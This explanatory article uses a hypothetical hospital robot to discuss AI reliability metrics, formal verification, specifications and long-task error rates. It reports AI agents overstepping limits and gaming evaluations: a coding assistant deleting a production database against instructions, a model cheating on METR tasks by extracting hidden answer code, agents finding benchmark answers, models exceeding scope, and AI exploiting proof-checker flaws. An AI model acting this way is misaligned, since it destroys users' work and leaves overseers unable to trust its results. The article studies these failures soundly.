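# Making AI systems trustworthy by methods other than scaling

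## What assurance of an AI system means

An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that people have good grounds to expect it to behave as it should. The idea is older than today's AI. The US National Academies' 1999 report *Trust in Cyberspace* laid the foundations of trustworthy computing, and in January 2002 Bill Gates sent a memo on the subject to all Microsoft employees. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists the overlapping properties that "trustworthy" covered after two decades of research: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. With machine learning, people also want to know how accurate a system is on new data, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether anyone can explain its decisions or answer for them.

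Much of the recent progress in AI came from scaling, which means giving a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data, training computation or computation per answer. Scaling deals only with the model, while formal verification, programming-language research, robotics and human-computer interaction also deal with what surrounds it, such as the statement of what the model should do, the code that carries out its decisions and the person who watches it.

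A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines and linen between the pharmacy and the wards, making about 200 trips a day at up to 1.2 metres per second. A nurse types a request in ordinary language, and a planner built on a large language model turns it into steps, such as collecting the insulin, taking the lift and waiting at bed 12. A neural network marks where people are in the camera images. Controller code converts the steps and the marked positions into wheel speeds and braking. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools or software, wrote that code. The nurse supervises from a screen, approves each unlocking of the medicine drawer and can stop the robot at any time. The planner can misread a request, the network can miss a patient in a wheelchair, the code can contain a bug and the nurse can click "approve" without looking. Evidence that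 one of these failures is unlikely rarely shows that another is unlikely too.

### Capability, reliability and assurance

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it should, including under changed conditions. Systems with the same average performance can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose a hospital tests two delivery robots many times on each of the same ten routes. One always fails on the route through the basement and never fails elsewhere. The other fails one time in ten on every route. Both complete 90 per cent of their deliveries, but the hospital can keep the first robot out of the basement, while staff cannot predict when the second will fail.

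*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for this. One of them, outcome consistency, distinguishes the two robots. For each task t, the tester measures the share of successful runs, pₜ, then averages (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks. The first robot scores 1 because every pₜ is either 0 or 1. The second scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. A route that always fails counts as much as one that always succeeds, because the metric measures only repeatability; the accuracy score covers success.

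Rabanser and colleagues' other metrics measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources from run to run (the rest of consistency), whether it still performs well when a tool times out or a user rephrases the request (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its success rate (predictability), and whether harm is limited when something goes wrong (their narrow definition of safety). Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For systems that act on the world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability, roughly whether the system can return to a working state after a failure, and governability, roughly whether people can keep it under control.

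Assurance is justified confidence, open to inspection by others, that a system has a stated property. A robot could be perfectly reliable and still lack assurance if nobody had good grounds for calling it reliable. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in that sense is a true-or-false statement about limits on a clearly defined property under stated conditions. "The robot is safe around patients" is too vague to qualify, but it could be replaced with a claim such as "During its first year, on dry floors, the robot touches a person on fewer than one trip in 100,000". Test results, inspections, simulations and audits can all serve as evidence, and an assurance case is the structured argument that connects them to the claim.

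### Tests and proofs

A test covers only a sample of cases. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trial trips without touching anyone. If the chance of contact were p per trip, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5 per cent once p passes about 3 in 10,000. So the trial supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that p is no higher than that. At 200 trips a day, that rate would still mean a contact about every 17 days. The calculation assumes that the trial trips are independent of one another and resemble the robot's later trips.

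A proof covers every case in a model. In this example, the model is that a robot moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do. Here it might be that the system must never allow a speed at which the robot cannot stop short of a stationary person it has detected. Suppose the AI agent left out the square, so that its code allows speed v whenever v/2a is smaller than the distance to the person. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, every test below 1 metre per second passes, because the faulty formula overestimates the stopping distance at those speeds. But at 1.2 metres per second and 0.65 metres from a patient, the code lets the robot continue, although it needs 0.72 metres to stop.

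An engineer can find that case without trying speeds one by one by using a solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. Work on software often uses SMT solvers, which also handle arithmetic and data structures. The engineer uses the solver to look for a speed and a distance that the code allows and the specification forbids. If the solver returns a pair, the pair is a counterexample and points to the bug. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many speeds and distances in the model. Formal verification means proving mathematically, as here, that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. Wing gives this as its advantage over testing, which can never cover every input when the number of inputs is large or infinite.

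The guarantee holds only when the model's assumptions do. A wet floor may halve the robot's braking force, which would double its stopping distance to 1.44 metres. The robot could then hit someone even though the proof contains no error.

Real software shows the same boundary. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved properties of it in Lean, a programming language also used for machine-checked mathematics. One theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any input below one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran 105 million automated tests on the library in April 2026. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends, and a crash in the part of the library that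 reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The theorem also does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

### What a proof rests on

Lean's runtime is part of the library's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Writers at the Ethereum Foundation describe the promise of formal verification as shrinking this base to a short list of components that people can examine closely. *What the Proofs Assume* gives such a list for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proofs cover its C code and, on some processors, its binary. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, hardware that works as documented, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. It omits the compiler where an automatic tool verifies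 the compiler's output. A similar list for the robot's braking proof would include the braking rate, the detector's report of where people are, and the specification itself.

Solvers are large programs that have bugs, so engineers keep them out of the trusted base by asking for a certificate, a record that lets a simple checker confirm the solver's result. For example, the numbers 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime. Finding these factors takes some searching, but one multiplication is enough to check them. The robot's counterexample is also a certificate, since anyone with a calculator can confirm it. When the solver reports that no counterexample exists, its certificate is a proof, which a small program called a proof checker accepts only if every step follows from the rules.

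All this depends on the verification method being sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. A sound verifier would never pass the controller with the missing square. It may still fail to prove something true, which wastes the engineer's time but doesn't mislead them. In July 2026 Lean's checker turned out to be unsound. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe how a malicious program could make it accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Openwall (2026) reports that a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic, had passed both Lean's checker and an independent one. In September Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness issues found by adversarial testing with AI.

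The developers of seL4 consider errors in the checker much less likely to cause trouble than wrong assumptions about hardware and low-level code. That ranking seems right for proofs that people write in good faith. It seems less reliable when an AI system writes both the code and the proof, because the system can search for flaws in the checker as well as for valid arguments. A second, independent checker helps, though Lean's developers warn that a single proof can exploit a different flaw in each.

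### Verification when a system has learned from data

Classical verification has the form M ⊨ P, which means "program M satisfies property P". When the environment matters, engineers add a description of it, E, which might include a wet floor, and prove E, M ⊨ P. For systems that learn, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, which means that model M satisfies property P for data D.

The property is often probabilistic in this setting. A program either deadlocks or it does not, but nobody expects a trained network to be right about every image. If D is a distribution of camera images from the wards, a requirement on the robot's detector might be

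Pr [M finds every person in x] ≥ 0.999, for images x drawn from D.

A guarantee of this kind allows systematic failure. Suppose one image in 2,000 shows a patient lying on the floor. The network could miss all of those patients and still meet the requirement, provided it did well enough on the rest. To rule this out, an engineer has to write a separate property for patients on the floor.

D causes more difficulty than P because it includes images the robot will meet later as well as those the developers already have. The developers have to specify a class of distributions (the wards by day and by night, with drip stands and walking frames) and show that P holds across it. The class can leave out conditions in which the detector doesn't need to work, such as under water. Wing points out that this approach can be circular, since the assumptions about unseen data may simply be the ones used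 to build the model. She suggests testing them with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description of the data simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it as verification proceeds. She also accepts that some properties, such as transparency, may never have a formal definition, in which case they cannot be verified.

Researchers have learned from deep learning that scaling up data makes a model more accurate. The later journal version of *Trustworthy AI* treats it as an open question whether more data also makes the model more robust or fairer, or leaves those properties unchanged.

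Researchers in formal methods use the name "verified AI" for systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematical requirements, and they group the obstacles into five challenges. One is modelling the environment. The people a robot meets in a hospital corridor are too varied to list, but if the model allows any behaviour, a collision is always possible and the verifier produces mostly false alarms. Another is specification. Nobody can define in logic what a person looks like to a camera, so engineers do better to specify how the whole robot must behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from any obstacle, and work out from that what the detector must do.

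The learned component also needs a model that a verifier can handle. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and a proof about a network may no longer hold if the network keeps learning after deployment. A fourth challenge is to make solvers and other computational engines handle systems of this size and calculate probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. The fifth is to make systems correct by construction, by building the requirements into the choice of data, the training and the assembly of the parts. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal that combines a verifier and a specification with a world model (a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings), faces the same obstacles on a larger scale.

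The model will never cover every environment, so a proof at design time is not enough, and each of the four fields contributes a different kind of assurance. Formal verification proves that a component, such as the controller code, meets its specification in every case the model covers. Programming-language techniques rule out whole classes of behaviour, such as the planner opening the medicine drawer without the nurse's approval. Robotics techniques limit the robot's actions during operation and override dangerous commands from any component. Human-computer interaction techniques make supervision effective by keeping alerts rare enough for the nurse to read and showing enough on the screen to tell a good plan from a bad one.

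## How far more compute and data improve reliability

A hospital whose robot fails too often can change the system around the model or wait for a better model. Waiting has often worked because developers release stronger models every few months, and a planner that misreads one request in 20 this year may misread one in 100 next year. But waiting is enough only if scaling reduces the failures the hospital cares about, and by enough for tasks as long as the robot's.

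### Fifteen models, run repeatedly

Rabanser and colleagues built agents on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes their bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

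Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. If a model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, could be set to zero, the team did so. Differences between runs then came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. The team also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed with probability 0.2, and with renamed or reformatted data. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and used a language model to search the record of each run for broken rules.

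Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7 per cent of tasks and the most accurate 80.0 per cent. On the twelve reliability metrics they compare like this:

| Metric | What it measures | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result on every run | 0.80 | 0.85 |
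| Trajectory consistency (mix) | Same kinds of action on every run | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Trajectory consistency (order) | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Resource consistency | Similar cost and time | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions change wording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
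| Calibration | Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | More confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | How mild the harm is when the agent breaks a rule | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is almost five times as high in the last column, but none of the four consistency scores differs by more than 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents able to solve a task often fail on another attempt. The agents choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order, and the amount of computation they use varies widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that this is because a larger model has more ways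 of solving a task, so its runs can differ more.

Most agents handle tool timeouts and changed date formats well, but many still do worse when the instructions are reworded, and the drop is larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Only a few sequences of tool calls make sense in τ-bench, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to start an entirely different web search. This is a reason to have the hospital robot's planner choose from a short list of steps, whichever model it runs on.

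Calibration has improved greatly. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or even worsened on GAIA. A planner that succeeds on 80 per cent of requests and reports "80 per cent confident" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the nurse decide which plans to check. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was still no better than chance at identifying which results to trust.

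The newest models also break far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They leave safety out because an average would hide the rare catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The metrics affect this result in both directions.

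Outcome consistency counts repeated failure the same as repeated success, so the least accurate agent scores 0.80, while three agents with accuracies between 62 and 71 per cent score about 0.70. An agent that goes from never completing a task to always completing it must pass through succeeding half the time, where its score falls to 0. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from weak agents losing the high scores they got for failing consistently. A more useful measure for a buyer is pass^k, which is how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts. The robot that fails only in the basement succeeds five times out of five on 90 per cent of its routes, compared with 59 per cent (0.9⁵) for the robot that fails one time in ten everywhere.

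Fault robustness has the opposite problem. Its trend line is flat because the test is too easy, and eight of the 15 agents, including the least accurate, already score 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the disruptions an agent meets in use, and leave out database migrations and new versions of a tool.

The Brier score, used as the overall predictability score, overstates how predictable the better models are. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always claims to be certain of success therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. Between the two agents in the table, overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85, and about four-fifths of that rise comes from predictability. If some of the gain in predictability is accuracy counted twice, reliability lags further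 behind accuracy than the overall score suggests.

The final version of the study corrected a mistake in how it calculated outcome consistency. The original formula overestimated variance by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, or 1.25 for five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, which the software raised to 0, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had reported consistency scores of 0.30 to 0.75 for 14 models. The corrected scores for 15 models range from 0.55 to 0.87. These still tend to be too high, because with five runs an agent that succeeds half the time will average 0.2 rather than 0.

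Princeton also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers: a readable file containing them, file paths that revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the benchmark on the web. The general trend held after these fixes.

So the claim that reliability lags accuracy is too broad. It holds for consistency and, on open-ended tasks, for an agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong. It doesn't hold for calibration or rule-following, and the study's evidence on tool failures is inconclusive. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, since successive models also differ in how developers trained them. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model.

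### What small errors do to long tasks

Suppose each of the hospital robot's trips takes 50 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the trip. The chance of a successful trip is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent, so about 79 of the day's 200 trips fail. For 99 per cent of trips to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.98 per cent of the time, which is one error in about 5,000 steps instead of one in 100. This calculation assumes the robot can't recover from errors, so a robot that detects it is at the wrong bed and turns back does better.

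The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people take on tasks that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant failure rate per minute of human time explained the data reasonably well. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 70 per cent becomes 49 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon.

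Measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a ratio of 0.09, whereas a constant failure rate would have predicted an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes. The ratio is rough, because METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the 50 per cent horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20.

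Ord has since withdrawn it. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post of February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits a Weibull curve, under which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. For AI agents Hamilton found values around 0.6. A horizon at success rate p is then (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k) times the 50 per cent horizon. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, the two models predict:

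| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The lower rows are too uncertain to rely on. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull does. He concludes that horizons at 99 per cent, a level that much useful work needs, are "deeply uncertain". Kwa and colleagues had already found that their dataset was too small to measure even the 95 per cent horizon with confidence.

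It is also unclear whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. Suppose an agent fails at a low constant rate on easy tasks and at a high constant rate on hard ones. As tasks get longer, it soon fails nearly all the hard ones. Its overall success rate then declines more slowly, because the successes that remain are mostly on easy tasks, and the curve flattens as though the failure rate had fallen within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can never rule out this explanation.

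Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. More generally, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is 1 for a constant rate, below 1 for a falling rate and above 1 for a rising one. Using METR's records of individual runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For each of the five strongest models in METR's original data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose length came from timing people. The result also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that a long task behaves like a short task continued. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, so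 it needs independent checking.

If errors compound as a trip goes on, it makes sense for the robot's builder to divide the trip into stages and check the result of each. If the failures belong to particular tasks, it makes more sense to identify those tasks and give them to people. Neither approach requires a new model. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found some support for the idea that failures belong to particular tasks. In METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent that independent runs would have produced.

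### How long the wait might be

Ord's 2025 paper used the constant-rate model to estimate how long higher reliability would take to arrive. The 50 per cent horizon was doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given task length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon did. For the 99.9 per cent horizon, the delay would be about six years.

Progress has been faster since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies partly on another outlet, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that figure is right and the trend continues, the constant-rate model gives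 delays of just under two years for 99 per cent reliability and just under three for 99.9 per cent. With k = 0.6, the delays are about three and nearly five years.

These delays are for software tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on work that requires judgement, and work in a hospital corridor differs from software work in most respects. The starting point is also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer.

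The arithmetic of long tasks is also the best argument for waiting for further scaling. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and raising that rate to 99.9 per cent gives it an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but they also found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were still in their context. Using a larger model did not fix this, although models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

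Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that if their reliability trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They also concede that reliability would stop mattering as a separate question if accuracy became high enough, which they put at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for autonomous work with high stakes. With 200 trips a day, the hospital robot would fail once every five days at 99.9 per cent and once every 500 days at 99.999 per cent. Whether a failure every five days is tolerable depends on whether the robot brings the linen late or gives a patient the wrong insulin.

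### Errors that scaling may leave in place

Scaling does not remove the cause of every error, and waiting for larger models would be a poor plan for the errors that remain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training data contained none. More text makes a model better at spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears only once in the data, the model has little to separate the true date from a plausible invention. The paper argues that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its data. More public data would make some of these facts less rare, but it is unlikely to include which cupboard on ward 7 holds the children's syringes, so the engineers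 of a hospital robot that needs this fact have to supply it themselves.

Benchmarks then reward the model for guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A planner that is 10 per cent sure of the cupboard gains 0.1 points on average by naming it and nothing by saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues suggest announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the planner scores better by asking the nurse unless it is more than 90 per cent sure. Developers can make this change for models of any size, and a larger model trained under the old scoring would still have a reason to guess.

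Other errors vary from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examine whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They split each model's error into bias, which recurs on every run, and variance, which changes between runs, and they call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For the delivery robot that always fails in the basement, the error there is all bias. The other robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each route, so its average squared error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, giving an error-incoherence of 90 per cent.

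Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate the problem. Using more computation per answer can reduce incoherence in some cases. If the planner drafts three independent plans, each right 90 per cent of the time, and the robot follows the majority, the chosen plan is right 97.2 per cent of the time. But the robot can't use voting to correct an action it has already taken, such as opening a drawer, and voting wouldn't help the robot that always fails in the basement.

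If one wording of a request in 100,000 misleads the planner, a nurse will hardly ever use it by accident, but an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works. Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models of many sizes against such attacks. Without training to resist attacks, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. When trained to resist them, larger models learned from fewer examples, but attackers with more computing power still succeeded more often. Because scaling helps both attackers and defenders, a buyer can't assume that the next model will be safer against attack. Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks from their tests, so their results don't cover this risk.

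### Staying within authorised scope

An agent can also fail by doing more than anyone asked. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Their compliance scores suggest that such violations are becoming rarer on routine customer-service tasks. Results from harder tasks in 2026 are mixed.

In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs, so a rise in measured capability can come partly from more cheating.

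*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship model, reports a large improvement on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI built the test itself, and the zero rate applies only to the kinds of situation in the test.

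Greater skill can itself make this kind of failure more likely. Suppose the robot's planner has to fetch insulin and finds the pharmacy's drawer locked. A weak planner gives up, but a stronger one may find another way to open it. A better model is more likely to complete the errand but, unless training has also made it better at staying within limits, it is also more likely to do so by an unauthorised route. OpenAI's result suggests that developers can train a model to stay within limits better in the situations covered by one test, but the improvement is not guaranteed to carry over to a hospital or to the next model. A hospital would therefore have to repeat its scope tests with every new model, and testers can count a breach only where someone has already written down what the robot may not do.

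## Writing down what the system must and must not do

The hospital wants its robot to be careful around patients, so someone has to write a specification such as "whenever a person is within 2 m, speed is at most 0.5 m/s". People can make mistakes even when turning simple requests into programs.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a language model for code that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the typical program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. But the user may have wanted a program that removes every number appearing more than once, which would return 1, 3, 4. If the numbers were beds on the robot's delivery list, the second program would leave bed 2 without its medicines. Both programs run without errors, so only a statement of the user's intention can show which is correct.

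### From an intention to a formula

For a single piece of code, engineers usually write a contract. A precondition states what must be true when the code starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. The user who wanted 1, 3, 4 could write the postcondition "a number is in the result exactly when it occurs once in the input". For a function that sets the robot's speed limit v from the distance d to the nearest obstacle and the braking rate a, the contract might be:

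- Precondition: d ≥ 0 and a > 0
- Postcondition: v ≥ 0 and v²/2a ≤ d

If a faulty sensor reports a distance of −1, the precondition fails and the contract no longer covers the result.

Lahiri places contracts in the middle of a range of specifications. Tests take the least effort to write, and each gives the right answer for one input. A program can check simple contracts while it runs, which covers every input it receives. Languages such as Dafny come with a verifier that can prove richer contracts for all inputs. At the far end of the range, a specification is so complete that a tool can generate the program from it. Lahiri and his colleagues have produced verified parsers for 20 network formats this way.

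A postcondition describes the moment when a function finishes, but the robot's speed rule has to hold throughout a trip. Temporal logic can express this. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, which is a record of the system's state at every moment. It adds operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("at some moment, now or later"). If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person and v is the robot's speed in metres per second, the rule becomes

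G (d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 0.5)

The arrow means "if … then". A single moment with a person 1.5 metres away and a speed of 0.8 breaks the rule.

Some requirements are too strict to impose without exception. No engineer can exclude every contact between a robot and the people in a busy corridor, so the specification limits the probability instead. In a probabilistic temporal logic, the claim that the robot touches a person on fewer than one trip in 100,000 becomes

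P < 0.00001 [F contact]

where each trace is one trip. At 200 trips a day, this allows up to 0.73 contacts a year on average. Checking such a formula requires a model that gives probabilities for what people and machines will do.

### Two holes in the speed rule

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the speed rule, because its speed is always zero. The builder therefore needs a second requirement that makes the robot do its job. "Every request is eventually followed by a delivery", or G (request → F delivered), looks right, but no record of finite length could ever show a violation, since the delivery might still come tomorrow. A deadline fixes this:

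G (request → F≤20 min (delivered or help called))

The robot can meet this requirement by calling for help when a bed blocks the lift.

The other problem is that d could mean the true distance or the distance the detector reports. The controller receives only the reported distance. If the formula uses it too, a robot can pass a seated patient at 1.2 metres per second and still comply when the detector misses the patient, because the "if" part of the rule is then false. The formula should use the true distance, and the builder should state separately how wrong the detector may be. For example, if the detector never overstates a distance by more than 0.3 metres, the controller has to slow down at a reported 2.3 metres. Missing a person violates that assumption entirely, and only evidence about the detector can show how often this happens.

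### Checking a specification

Engineers can check a program against its specification, but they have nothing comparable to check the specification against. As Lahiri points out, the only authority on what the user meant is the user. In practice, engineers can collect behaviours whose status everyone agrees on and see whether the formula sorts them correctly. It helps to choose them before looking at the formula. For the robot, they might include these:

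| Behaviour | Should it be allowed? | Does the speed rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a patient at 1.5 m, moving at 0.4 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Passes a patient at 1.5 m, moving at 1.0 m/s | No | No |
| Brakes as hard as it can from 1.2 m/s when a visitor steps out of a doorway 1.5 m ahead | Yes | No |
| Stays on its charger all day despite requests | No | Yes |
| Passes an undetected patient at 1 m, moving at 1.2 m/s | No | Yes, if d is the reported distance |

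The doorway example exposes a further problem. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.7 seconds to slow from 1.2 to 0.5 metres per second, so it breaks the rule however well it reacts. The builder might allow one second for slowing down:

G (d ≤ 2 → F≤1 s (v ≤ 0.5))

The next check is to mutate an acceptable behaviour, deliberately changing it into something wrong, and see whether the formula rejects the result. Suppose that beside the visitor the robot repeatedly speeds up from 0.5 to 0.9 metres per second and slows down again. Each cycle takes 0.8 seconds, so the robot is never more than a second away from an acceptable speed, and the new formula allows it. A better repair is to require that, whenever someone is within 2 metres, the robot is either moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second or braking as hard as it can.

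Lahiri's method for contracts turns these checks into scores. A specification should accept the correct output of every test, a property he calls soundness (unrelated to the soundness of a verifier). It should also reject mutated outputs, and the share it rejects measures its completeness. He applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. The specification rejects the mutated answers 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3, but it accepts 2 alone and an empty list, so it would score 50 per cent on these four mutations. It should also have required the result to include every element found in both lists.

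Expert reviewers had labelled that specification "strong". Across the whole evaluation, the automated check found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. But a high score can be misleading if there are few tests or the mutations don't resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

An engineer can also use a solver to search for a behaviour that one version of a specification allows and another forbids. Comparing the one-second version of the speed rule with the braking version would reveal the robot that keeps speeding up and slowing down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI systems could generate such cases and criticise proposed specifications.

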